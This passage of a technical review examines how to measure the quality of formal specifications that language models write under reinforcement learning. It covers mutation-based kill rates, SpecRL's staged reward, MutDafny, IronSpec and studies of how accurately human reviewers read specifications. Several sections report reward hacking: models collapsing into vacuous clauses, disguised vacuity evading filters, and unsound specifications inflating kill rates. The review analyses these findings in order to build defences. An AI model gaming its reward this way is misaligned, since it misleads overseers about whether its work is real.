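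A script scores a specification by turning the condition Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) into a function and running it on every altered pair. The paper reports the resulting kill rate as "completeness".

To make the tests harder, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then reads the existing specification and its test results and looks for wrong outputs that would still get through. If it finds any, the pipeline generates more tests aimed at that weakness. Because the tests concentrate on what the existing specification misses, a kill rate of 25% doesn't mean that a specification admits three-quarters of all wrong outputs, and scores are comparable only when they come from the same tests.

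The pipeline produced 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs, about 12 each, at an API cost of about $250, or five cents a program. The largest source was Py2Dfy, a collection of translated Python programs from Yan and colleagues, but only 4,663 of its 15,906 programs (29%) got usable tests. The pipeline could not build a test file for 7,737 programs, often because the method was inside a class. It dropped another 1,146 because their specifications did not compile into a runnable check. A developer who relies on this kill rate would have no measurement for programs like these, which is a reason to send some of them to human reviewers.

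### The staged reward

Each output passes through four stages, and an output that fails at one stage earns nothing for the later ones.

| Stage | Reward added |
|---|---|
| The output contains a Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects altered pairs | 0.50 × kill rate |

On the four tests for `Max`, the weak specification earns a reward of 0.625, the strong one 0.875 and the complete one 1. In the earlier example of eight answers to `Max`, all three verified specifications had an advantage of about +1.29. With the staged reward, if the five failures all compile, the complete specification's advantage is about +2.07, each weak one's is +0.76 and each failure's is -0.72. A group in which all eight answers verify now also affects the model, as long as their kill rates differ.

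The incentive to leave out hard clauses is smaller but remains. An output that compiles but doesn't verify earns 0.20. If the weak version of `Max` always verifies, it always earns 0.625. The complete version earns 1 when it verifies and 0.20 when it doesn't, so its average reward is higher only if it verifies more than about 53% of the time.

The whole reward is zero if an output changes the method's signature or code, or contains `assume`. A second rule also sets it to zero for vacuous clauses such as `ensures true`, `ensures x == x` and `requires false`. Huang and colleagues report that without the second rule, the model quickly collapsed into writing such clauses. The reward values encouraged this because a vacuous specification that verifies would earn 0.50 even with a kill rate of zero, compared with 0.20 for an ambitious specification that fails.

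The second rule makes a count of vacuous specifications less informative. Once the listed patterns earn nothing, training pushes the model to stop writing them whether or not its specifications improve. A filter that searched only for those patterns would also miss disguised versions like the `-1.111 == -1.111` that Yan and colleagues found, which would still earn 0.50. A developer who wants to track vacuity during such a run therefore needs a different check from the one in the reward. One option is to have Dafny try to prove Pre ⇒ Post for arbitrary inputs and outputs, without the program. If the proof succeeds, the specification allows any output, however it is worded.

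### The findItem case

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rewards with `findItem`, a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and sets `found` to true or false. The pipeline made eight tests for this method. In two of them, `found` is true although the item is not in the list. In the other six, `found` is false although the item is in the list, and in three of those the item is in first position.

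The reference specification requires a matching item to exist if `found` is true. It doesn't constrain the case where `found` is false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a yes-or-no comparison like the one in Re:Form added the reverse condition, but only for the first item in the list. The SpecRL model wrote the condition in both directions for every position.

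| Specification | Wrongly found (2) | Missed in first position (3) | Missed later (3) | Kill rate | Staged reward | Yes-or-no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | rejects 2 | rejects 0 | rejects 0 | 2/8 | 0.625 | full credit |
| Re:Form-style | rejects 2 | rejects 3 | rejects 0 | 5/8 | 0.81 | full credit |
| SpecRL | rejects 2 | rejects 3 | rejects 3 | 8/8 | 1.00 | full credit |

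The last column shows why the second model stopped where it did. Its specification already had full credit because it was stronger than the reference, so completing the reverse condition would have added no reward. The reward stopped increasing even earlier than the paper suggests, because matching the reference is enough for full credit. The extra condition on the first item therefore added no reward either, and the model presumably arrived at it by chance or from its earlier training.

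The perfect score doesn't guarantee that the specification is complete. `found` has only two possible values, so each input has exactly one wrong output, and how thoroughly the tests check the specification depends on which inputs DeepSeek-V3 proposed. If no test placed the item beyond the third position, a specification that covered only the first three positions would also score 8/8.

### Results on unfamiliar programs

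For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues started with the models that Yan and colleagues had prepared by supervised training and trained two versions of each, using different rewards. The rewards differed only in the last stage, which was either the kill rate or the yes-or-no comparison with the reference. The researchers then tested the models on DafnyComp-Spec, a set of 232 programs not used in training, with eight attempts per program. The table gives the average result of a single attempt for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent.

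| | Before reinforcement learning | Reference-based reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 67.03 | 78.02 | 78.50 |
| Verifies | 5.44 | 7.81 | 10.40 |
| Kill rate | 18.15 | 17.58 | 24.30 |
| Spec superiority rate | 2.93 | 3.02 | 5.87 |

SpecRL had the best result in every row. The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness. These match the results for eight attempts per program, where verification rose from 11.21% to 16.81% and the kill rate from 21.35% to 27.00%.

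In the table's kill rates, an output that doesn't compile counts as zero. Dividing by the share that compiles gives a kill rate among compiling outputs of about 27.1% before reinforcement learning, 22.5% with the reference-based reward and 31.0% with SpecRL. So roughly half of SpecRL's gain of 6.15 points came from writing more files that compile, and the rest from stronger specifications. With the reference-based reward, the specifications that compiled became clearly weaker on these tests, but the table shows a loss of only 0.57 points because more files compiled.

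Unlike the training reward, the evaluation also counts specifications that compile but do not verify. Only 10.40% of the SpecRL model's outputs verified. Even if all of these rejected every altered pair, they would account for only 10.40 points of the measured 24.30% kill rate, so at least 57% of that rate comes from specifications that Dafny did not verify.

### Removing the verification gate

The most useful result for designing a drift chart comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Huang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model once without the kill rate in the reward and once without the verification stage, which let outputs earn kill-rate credit even if they failed to verify. The figures are again percentages for single attempts on DafnyComp-Spec.

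| 1.5B model | Verifies | Kill rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.72 | 17.80 |
| Full SpecRL reward | 4.42 | 22.24 |
| No kill rate in the reward | 4.15 | 19.11 |
| No verification stage | 1.56 | 29.42 |

Without the verification stage, the model had by far the highest kill rate, 29.42%, and the lowest verification rate. Dafny verified only about 3 fewer of its 1,856 outputs than of the starting model's, but it verified the full method's outputs nearly three times as often. At least 95% of the kills came from specifications that Dafny did not verify. A developer who looked only at the kill rate would have picked this run as the best of the four, even though Dafny verified hardly any of its specifications.

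The kill rate is easy to raise in this way because it only measures what a specification rejects. For `Max`, the clause `ensures m == 7` scores 4/4 by rejecting 14, 100, 3 and 99, but it also rejects 4, the correct answer for [3,1,4,1,5]. A specification that rejects everything gets a perfect score on any list of mutants. Verification normally prevents this by establishing soundness.

Huang and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation, that these specifications may describe the programs better but are hard to prove. The two numbers are not enough to tell whether this is right, since a missing loop invariant also makes verification fail. Running each specification on the recorded true outputs would show how often it rejects correct behaviour, with almost no extra computation. If the acceptance rate stayed high while the verification rate fell, the model would be having trouble with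 proofs, whereas if both fell, it would be writing false specifications.

The run without the kill rate in its reward is a milder warning. Its kill rate among compiling outputs fell from about 26.8% in the starting model to 24.5%, assuming that it compiled about 78% of the time, as the paper describes for the trained variants generally. Its overall kill rate still rose from 17.80% to 19.11%, because the starting model compiled only 66.33% of the time. The fall among compiling outputs agrees with the weakening that Yan and colleagues saw under a verifier-only reward.

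Huang and colleagues also argue that stronger specifications help programs verify, because Dafny checks each caller against the specification of the method it calls. The mechanism is real, but this experiment provides little evidence for it. Adding the kill rate to the reward raised the verification rate from 4.15% to 4.42%, a gain of about 5 outputs out of 1,856.

### What a rewarded kill rate still measures

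Training ran for 20 passes with eight attempts each, so the pipeline scored about 160 specifications per training program against the same dozen or so tests. The model never saw the tests, but habits that raised the score still became more common, including any that work only because of how DeepSeek-V3 tends to choose wrong outputs.

Testing on DafnyComp-Spec rules out the possibility that the kill rate rose merely because the model had learned what to write for particular training programs. But the same pipeline built both the training and evaluation tests, so the model may still have adapted to their style. If the pipeline rarely proposed negative outputs for empty arrays, for example, neither set of tests would expose the loose clause "`m` is negative" for `Max`.

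The choice of checkpoint adds to the problem. Huang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and kept the one with the highest average reward on a validation set from Py2Dfy. The kill rate accounts for half of the maximum reward and is again measured on tests from the same pipeline. If a model had begun to exploit those tests, its reward would have risen, and this procedure would have favoured the checkpoints that exploited them.

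The spec superiority rate is better evidence because it relies on proofs against a reference and does not use the altered pairs. SpecRL doubled this rate without rewarding it, and scored higher than the model whose reward included that comparison. This makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to score well on the tests. The numbers are small, though. With eight attempts per program, the starting model matched or exceeded the reference at least once on 15 of the 232 programs, the reference-trained model on 18 and the SpecRL model on 21. The measure is also only as strict as the reference, which in the `findItem` case rejected just 2 of 8 tests.

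The kill rate is still worth recording when it is part of the reward. If it falls, something has gone wrong. A rise shows that the optimisation is working, but the developer needs a second set of mutants to know whether the specifications have improved.

### How a held-out mutant set should differ

Testing on new programs is necessary but not enough to track drift. Wang and colleagues kept the problems for supervised training, reinforcement learning and testing separate, and fixed their test cases before any model wrote a specification. Fixing the tests in advance matters because a change in the score between two checkpoints then has to come from the model.

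The wrong answers should also come from a different source than those used in the reward. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested Verus specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces. Verus is a verifier for the Rust language, and Codeforces is a competitive programming site. Besides the site's official tests, the researchers used "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's solutions after those solutions had passed the official tests. The hacks exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed, and measured success fell steadily as the researchers added more tests and more varied ones. A model judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so it would have been a poor substitute. Most training programs have no archive of hacks, but a developer can at least generate wrong answers with a different language model and different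 instructions from those used for the reward, or plant faults in the code instead of altering its outputs.

SpecRL's tests also leave some kinds of error out. They alter the output of one method per program, so the specifications of any other methods affect the reward only through verification. Nor do they check whether a precondition admits inputs that the task forbids. Wang and colleagues include such invalid inputs among their negative tests. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a search method that should only accept sorted arrays, where a specification that checks nothing but the array's length lets [3,2,3] through. Both teams also test whether specifications accept correct outputs, the check that would have exposed `ensures m == 7`. (Readers who compare the papers should note that Agarwal and colleagues use "soundness" for rejecting wrong behaviour, which Huang and colleagues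 call completeness.)

SpecRL takes the correct outputs from the program that the model is annotating, so if a bug makes the program return a wrong output, that output is treated as correct. Where possible, the correct outputs should come from another source. Wang and colleagues use a separate reference solution to the same problem.

Slower checking is also practical on a held-out set. SpecRL runs each specification as code, which excludes those that cannot run, such as ones with a condition on all integers. Huang and colleagues describe having Dafny try to prove that the specification rejects each altered pair instead. This took an average of 7.7 seconds per program on ten sample programs, compared with about 1 second for running the code, and they judged it too slow for training. They measured 13.5 seconds per program for programs from DafnyComp-Spec. At that rate, checking all 232 would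 take about 52 minutes on a single machine, which is practical once per checkpoint.

Finally, the held-out score must not influence the reward or the choice of checkpoint. A developer who keeps the checkpoint that scores best on it is optimising against it, and will need another held-out set to tell whether the improvement is real.

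## MutDafny and IronSpec: surviving mutants as a list for human review

SpecRL plants faults in a method's outputs. The alternative is to plant them in the method's code and rerun the verifier. Any faulty program that still verifies may have exposed a gap in the specification, and a reviewer can read these programs one at a time.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that tests Dafny specifications by mutating the code. The tool takes a program that verifies, makes one small change to the code but not the annotations, and runs Dafny again. If verification fails, the mutant is killed. If verification succeeds, the mutant survives, either because the specification has a gap or because the change did not affect the program's behaviour.

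### Three mutants of Max

Suppose `Max` has the following body and the weak specification from the first section, which requires a non-empty array and ensures only that `m` is at least as large as every element.

```
m := -1;
for i := 0 to a.Length
  invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= m
{
  if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
}
```

| Change to the code | Effect | Weak specification | Complete specification |
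|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | always returns -1 | killed | killed |
| `m := -1` becomes `m := 1` | returns 1 for [0] | survives | killed |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | none | survives | survives |

The mutant that starts from 1 exposes the gap in the weak specification. It returns 1 for the array [0], which the specification allows because 1 is at least as large as 0. The `>=` mutant differs from the original program only by sometimes replacing `m` with an equal value, so its output always matches the original's. Testers call this an equivalent mutant. A correct specification cannot rule it out, so reviewing it wastes time.

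Kills can also be misleading, because Dafny checks loop invariants as well as postconditions, and invariants guarantee nothing to callers. If `Max` had another invariant, that `m` is either -1 or one of the elements scanned so far, the original code would still verify, but the mutant that starts from 1 would break that invariant before the first pass. MutDafny would record a kill even though the `ensures` line was as weak as before. Amaral and colleagues count invariants as part of the specification, so their kill rates include any such cases. If the model also writes the invariants during training, this kill rate could rise while the postconditions stay the same.

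### What MutDafny found in 794 programs

MutDafny has 40 mutation operators, each a kind of change it can make. Thirty come from mutation tools for other languages. Amaral and colleagues derived the other ten from public Dafny projects. They examined 1,475 commits whose messages suggested a bug fix, and reversed recurring fixes to introduce the bugs instead. For example, one of these operators swaps neighbouring statements, and another replaces a variable with one of the same type.

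The researchers ran the tool on 794 programs, most from DafnyBench and the rest from an Amazon encryption library and a Dafny model of the Ethereum virtual machine.

| Outcome | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 76,517 | 64.6% |
| Survived | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Invalid program, never verified | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Verifier timed out | 486 | 0.4% |

Without the invalid and timed-out mutants, the kill rate is 71.5%. The paper reports 82%, apparently because it averages the kill rates of individual programs, which gives a short program with few mutants as much weight as a long one.

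Nearly two-thirds of the surviving mutants were in methods and functions with no postconditions, where survival is unsurprising. That left 11,035, too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 files at random, and one person spent eight hours reading the 284 survivors in those files' methods with postconditions. Of the 284, 77 pointed to a weak specification, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 remained unclear. The judgments about the 77 are the best supported, because strengthening the specifications killed all of those mutants.

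The 77 mutants came from five weak specifications, or one per 241 lines of code. Three of the five are for methods that return a list, such as the elements two arrays have in common. Each requires every element in the list to belong there but lets the method leave elements out, so an empty list satisfies the specification. The fourth, for inserting a value into a search tree, doesn't require the value to be in the tree afterwards. The fifth, for adding up two numbers' common divisors, only compares the sum with each divisor separately, much as the weak version of `Max` compares `m` with each element. All five weaknesses are omissions, like the ones that Yan and colleagues' models learned to make.

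Four of the five specifications that the paper calls real-world come from programs that language models generated for an earlier study. Other researchers had already found three of those four.

### The cost of finding one weak specification

About 27% of the survivors pointed to a weakness, but that figure overstates the method's value, because a second mutant that exposes the same gap adds little. The number of distinct weak specifications found is a better measure for a team paying for review. Amaral and colleagues found one such specification for every 57 survivors they read, or one for every 1.6 hours of work.

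The five specifications accounted for 27, 25, 12, 11 and 2 of the 77 mutants. A reviewer could save time by grouping the survivors by method and moving to the next method as soon as one survivor exposes a gap. Reading only a random sample is riskier, because someone who read a random half of the survivors would have missed the specification with two mutants about a quarter of the time.

Five of the 24 files were weak, or 21%, but the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 40%. At the same reading speed, review could take from under an hour to about three and a half hours per weak file.

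It is also unclear whether reviewing the list of mutants works better than simply reading the specifications, because Amaral and colleagues did not compare the two. The 24 files contain 79 functions and methods, so eight hours allows about six minutes for each, which may be enough to check a short specification against its description. Reading can also reveal that the program reflects a misunderstanding of the task, whereas mutants only show where the specification is looser than the program.

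Equivalent mutants account for the largest share of the reading, at 55%. Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on the program, not its specification. In the specification-writing tasks of Yan, Huang and their colleagues, the program is the same at every checkpoint, so a reviewer could mark its equivalent mutants once and never read them again. If a reviewer had already marked the 157 in this sample, 127 mutants would have remained to read, or about 25 for each weak specification.

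*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this review. It searches for an input on which a surviving MutDafny mutant and the original program behave differently. Such an input shows that the mutant is not equivalent to the original, and it gives the reviewer a concrete example to judge. A specification can still be weak when MutDafny produces no survivors. Two of the paper's authors inspected methods with no survivors, found behaviour that the specifications left open, and designed nine more operators to expose it.

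### IronSpec: mutating the specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes one operator in the specification and leaves the code alone. It looks for a stricter specification that the program also meets, which would mean the original was looser than it had to be. It filters the changed versions in four steps.

1. Dafny tries to prove that the new version is equivalent to the original or weaker. If the proof succeeds, IronSpec discards the version.
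2. IronSpec discards versions that have become vacuous.
3. Dafny verifies the whole program against each remaining version. Those that verify survive.
4. Where one survivor is stricter than another, the reviewer sees only the stricter one.

For preconditions, IronSpec reverses the test and looks for a looser version that still verifies. In the weak specification of `Max`, changing `a.Length > 0` to `a.Length >= 0` gives a precondition that every array meets. The body still verifies, so this version survives, and the reviewer can see from it that the original precondition excluded empty arrays unnecessarily. But changing a single operator in the postcondition "`m` is at least as large as every element" can't produce the missing clause that `m` is one of the elements. IronSpec would therefore catch only the faulty precondition, and MutDafny would catch only the faulty postcondition.

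IronSpec also depends on the existing proof. One weak specification that Amaral and colleagues found describes the elements common to two arrays. Changing `==>` to `<==>` would fix it, but Dafny cannot prove the stricter version without an additional loop invariant, so IronSpec would discard that version as a failure. MutDafny exposed the weakness with two mutants, one of which exited a loop immediately after entering it.

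Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications. Eight were small examples with planted bugs. The other six came from open-source verified systems, where they found ten bugs that the systems' developers confirmed. Specification mutation gave the first hint for only two of the ten. One of these was in a verified file server, whose specification let the server answer certain requests with an error every time.

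The paper reports 61 surviving mutations, of which 13 were false alarms. But 36 of the 61 came from examples with planted bugs, where there was always something to find. In the open-source systems, 13 of the 25 survivors were false alarms, and the 25 led to two bugs. That is one bug per 12 or 13 survivors, far better than MutDafny's one in 57. The filtering shortens the list but doesn't make the remaining survivors easier to judge, and each took longer to investigate than MutDafny's, from tens of minutes to hours.

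### IronSpec's other two checks

IronSpec's sanity checker, a much simpler check, found five of the ten bugs. It scans a specification's text without running the verifier and raises a flag in four cases.

| Flag | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | no postcondition mentions any input |
| High | no postcondition constrains any output |
| Medium | the postconditions constrain only part of the output |
| Low | the postconditions depend on only part of the input |

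Two of the bugs it found were in Amazon's encryption library. The specifications of the library's main `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods were so loose that an implementation could return a single zero byte for any input and still verify. Both bugs were medium flags, and each took less than an hour to confirm.

The checker would have caught several of the failures described earlier. Cowbell Packing's only postcondition, `result >= 0`, mentions no input, so it gets a high flag. The game board constructor also gets one, because none of its fifteen padded postconditions refers to the board. The weak version of `Max` gets no flag, because its postcondition mentions both `a` and `m`. If developers added this check to the reward, a model could learn to avoid the flags with clauses such as `m == m || a.Length == 0`.

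Goldweber and colleagues also propose spec-testing proofs, in which a person picks a specific input and output and has Dafny prove that the specification rejects the pair. For the weak version of `Max`, a reviewer might try to prove that it rejects 100 for [3,1,4,1,5]. The proof fails, which could mean that the specification is weak or that Dafny needs help. The reviewer then tries to prove that the specification accepts 100. This proof succeeds, which shows that the specification is weak. Of the 70 proofs the researchers wrote for small examples, 21 needed extra help, with an average of 1.7 added lines.

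These proofs revealed three bugs in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain network agree even if some are hostile. One bug left out an action that attackers should have been able to take, and another let them use honest participants' signatures that they had never received. The errors partly cancelled out, so the safety proof passed until the researchers corrected the first.

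In an audit, reviewers could use spec-testing proofs to document a verdict of "weak". The proof would show that the specification allows 100, so another reviewer could dispute only whether 100 is a wrong answer.

### How Dafny detects vacuous proofs

Vacuity detection in model checking, which verifies a system by exploring the states it can reach, is also based on searching for stricter versions of a property that still hold. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, credit Beer and colleagues with the first efficient algorithm, which covered a restricted set of properties. A typical vacuous property is a rule whose condition never arises. For example, "every request gets a reply" holds in a system that never receives a request, and so does "every request shuts the system down".

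In program verification, the usual cause is contradictory assumptions. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, gives the example of a rule that requires `x > 2` and `x < 1`. No value of `x` meets both conditions, so the rule passes whatever the program does.

Dafny 4.4 introduced warnings for such cases (Dafny, 2023), and *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) explains how they work. To prove a postcondition, Dafny gives its solver the preconditions, a description of the code and the negation of the postcondition. If these cannot all be true together, the postcondition must hold. The solver also returns an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the statements that is contradictory by itself. Dafny labels each statement beforehand to identify which ones are in the core, and then draws one of three conclusions.

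- If the negated postcondition is not in the core, the other statements contradict one another. The proof would have worked for any postcondition, and Dafny warns of contradictory assumptions.
- If a precondition is in none of the cores, no proof needed it, and Dafny warns that it is unnecessary.
- If a line of code is in none of the cores, someone could change it without breaking the proof. Dafny lists such lines in a log.

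A contradictory precondition such as `requires false` triggers the first warning. The precondition `a.Length > 0` in the weak version of `Max` should trigger the second, because the loop also works on empty arrays. `ensures true` should trigger neither, because its negation is false regardless of the assumptions and therefore belongs to the core. The log would at least show that the proof hardly used the code.

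A flag describes the proof, and the specification may still be fine. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that people who verify systems do not regard every vacuity as a problem. Tomb and Joshi got 707 warnings on four Dafny codebases, and about three-quarters concerned unnecessary assumptions or intermediate steps. Another 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction. The most serious finding was an inconsistency in Dafny's background axioms, which caused 69 warnings. The developers have since fixed it.

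Some faults produce no warning. The solver does not always return the smallest core, so the core can include an unnecessary precondition. More importantly, a precondition can exclude almost every input without being contradictory or unnecessary. Suppose a model writes `requires a.Length == 1` and `ensures m == a[0]` for `Max`, with matching invariants. Some arrays have one element, so there is no contradiction, and the proof needs the precondition because the postcondition is false for [3,5]. The sanity checker also flags nothing, and the mutant that starts from 1 is killed. MutDafny would expose the fault only if it happened to produce a mutant that gives wrong results on longer arrays, such as one that stops after the first element.

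The simplest defence is to run each precondition on a stored list of inputs that the task allows and record the fraction it accepts. This specification would reject both [3,1,4,1,5] and the empty array.

### Which checks to run on every episode

These checks take very different amounts of time. In Yan and colleagues' run, the 3B model produced about ten episodes a second. MutDafny took 22 minutes per program on average, though half of the programs took between 2 and 13 minutes. At the 22-minute average, keeping up with that run would require about 13,000 copies of MutDafny in parallel. Even checking the 232 programs of DafnyComp-Spec would take about 85 machine-hours per checkpoint, compared with 52 minutes for Huang and colleagues' slower check of altered outputs.

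| Check | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity flags | no verifier call | every episode |
| Preconditions run on stored inputs | no verifier call | every episode with stored inputs |
| Dafny's vacuity warnings | 20% to 73% more verification time in total | every accepted episode |
| IronSpec's specification mutants | under 30 seconds for small programs, up to 3 hours for large systems, on 21 servers | a sample |
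| MutDafny's code mutants | 22 minutes per program | a sample or a fixed panel |
| Reading MutDafny's survivors | 1.7 minutes each, about 20 minutes per file | experts, on a smaller sample |

The extra time for vacuity warnings comes mostly from a few hard proofs, and the median proof took at most 6% longer. But tracking the cores also makes some proofs fail. Across Tomb and Joshi's four codebases, failures rose from 6 to 28, out of almost 23,000 proof goals. Developers should calculate the reward from an ordinary verification run and collect the warnings in a separate one. Otherwise the model would sometimes lose its reward because core tracking made a proof fail, most likely on the hardest proofs, which would add to the incentive to write easy specifications.

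## How accurately experts read specifications, and how often they agree

Even after automatic checks, a person still has to decide whether a specification matches its task. There is little evidence on how well people do this, but most of it suggests that they approve too many weak specifications. Two reviewers can also agree on most specifications but disagree on most of those that either one rejects.

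### Human labels checked by tests and proofs

The most direct evidence for Dafny comes from a dataset based on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) had language models write Dafny programs with specifications for these exercises. They inspected the programs that verified and labelled the postconditions strong, weak or wrong. When they were unsure, they consulted the original exercises and discussed the case. With one type of prompt, GPT-4 produced 114 verified programs, and they labelled the postconditions of 103 strong.

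Discussing doubtful cases corrects only the mistakes that somebody already suspects. If a reader overlooks a gap, they don't doubt the specification, and nobody discusses it.

Lahiri compared these labels with an automatic metric. Each exercise has three tests, and each test pairs an input with its correct output. His script replaces the method's body with a line that returns the test's output, then has Dafny try to prove the postconditions for that input. A correct specification should pass. The script then changes the output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an element from an array or adding a small number to an integer, and runs Dafny again. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs for which the proof fails. Like the slower check that Huang and colleagues tried, the metric works for specifications that cannot run as code.

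One exercise is to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the answer is [4,5]. GPT-4's specification requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays and forbids duplicates. It rejects [6] but allows [4] or [5] alone because, like the specification that Amaral and colleagues found for the same task, it lets the method leave elements out. Misu and colleagues had labelled GPT-4's specification strong, and it scored 0.6.

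A failed proof doesn't necessarily show that a specification rejects an output, since Dafny sometimes fails to prove true statements. Lahiri argues that this should rarely matter here, because Dafny has already proved the same conditions for the correct output and the second proof differs only in one value. That is plausible, but he presents it as a conjecture.

Lahiri could apply the metric to 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. He gives no independent reason for choosing 0.66, so it might not separate the labels as neatly on new data.

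At least three of the "strong" labels were too generous. Two were for the specifications for shared elements and for the largest difference between two elements, described in the first section. The third was for a method that should remove one array's elements from another, but whose specification also lets it drop elements that should stay. Three out of 64 is about 5%, but the error rate may be higher among the other 89 specifications. Some of those were left out because they use recursive functions or quantifiers (statements about all or some values) that Dafny could not handle in these tests, and human readers may find them harder too.

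In three other cases, the label was reasonable and the test was wrong. Misu and colleagues had miscopied values from Python, such as writing 31 instead of 32. An auditor should therefore investigate a disagreement between a reviewer and a test before blaming either.

*DafnyCert* describes a stricter check on 218 of the labels from Misu and colleagues. The tool certifies that a specification is weak with an input that separates a surviving mutant from the original program. To certify that a specification is strong, it calls the original method twice on the same input and has Dafny prove that the results are equal. The proof can use only the method's specification, so it succeeds only if the specification allows a single output.

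The certificates contradicted 20 of the 218 labels (9%). In 19 of the 20, the human label was "strong" and the certificate showed weakness. If the remaining label was "weak" and the certificate showed strength, and if the labellers marked fewer than 58 of the 218 as weak, then they missed more than a quarter of the certified weak specifications.

Some of those 19 labels may still be defensible, because the tool counts a specification as strong only if it allows exactly one output for each input. The specification for shared elements would fail this standard even with `<==>` in place of `==>`, since it would allow both [4,5] and [5,4], which are both good answers to the exercise.

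Specifications written by people have gaps too. Feng and Sergey tested Lean specifications in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions. They used property-based testing, which generates many inputs automatically and checks whether a stated property holds for each. They flagged about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as underspecified. Some of these may be loose on purpose, for example in leaving open the order of the shared elements. Even so, publication in a well-known benchmark is probably not enough to make a specification a safe reference.

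### Controlled studies of reading

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested in *STL* how well people can judge what a formal specification allows. They first reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were easy to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

The study's 62 participants came from a general pool of volunteers and from formal methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. A case showed a starting position and a specification for the blue team's moves, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how values change over time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game and, if not, whether an allowed plan could lose or no plan could meet the specification. They earned money for each correct answer.

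On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to get 15 right.

Participants gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, but the reverse was true for specifications that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. With `Max`, the equivalent mistake would be to check that the weak specification allows 5 for [3,1,4,1,5] without checking whether it also allows 100.

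Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Greater familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), and scores still varied widely among these thirteen. They were also very confident, and just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Rechecking only the verdicts that reviewers feel unsure about would therefore miss many errors.

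Presenting the specifications in English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, but all the specifications in the study were fairly short.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the first study. The teaching does not explain the increase, because there was no significant difference between participants who had no active learning, active learning alone, or active learning with feedback.

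In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked participants to translate short formulas in linear temporal logic into English, and English sentences into formulas. The logic describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The researchers began the study after attending a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake explaining the logic and neither he nor the audience noticed. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

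| Task | Students, written survey | Researchers | Students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The students had taken a university course that covered the logic, and all 29 researchers had some experience with it. The researchers did better than the students but still misread about one formula in seven.

Some of their mistakes would create weak specifications. One question asked for a formula stating that a red light is on in exactly one state. A researcher wrote that the light is on at some point and off in every later state. This formula also allows the light to flash several times before it finally goes off. Two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made errors based on the same assumption, that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on.

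Experience may improve accuracy more than short courses do. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with Z, an older specification language, in which years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. In another study of Z, students taking a specification course correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations.

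### How far the findings carry over to Dafny and Lean

The 45% figure is a poor estimate of a Dafny or Lean reviewer's accuracy. Most participants in that experiment were not experts, and the game and notation were new to many of them. Mistakes about "until" and "eventually" also don't arise in an ordinary Dafny postcondition, which relates one input to one output. The labels from Misu and colleagues, which agreed with the certificates 91% of the time, are a better guide to what careful researchers can do with short programs.

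The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had to look for a bad case among everything a specification allowed, as a reviewer of `Max` must. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues and again found that people had more trouble recognising sequences that violated a formula than sequences that satisfied it. The 19 overgenerous Dafny labels fit this pattern, although DafnyCert's strict definition of strength makes disagreements in that direction more likely.

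Reviewers in real audits can run a verifier and try examples, which could make them more accurate than the participants in both temporal logic studies, who could do neither. But rarer faults could make reviewers less accurate. Half of the specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment were faulty, while a reviewer who finds a fault in only one of every twenty may start to expect the next specification to be fine.

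### Agreement between two reviewers

When most specifications are good, two reviewers will agree often even if neither is paying much attention. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

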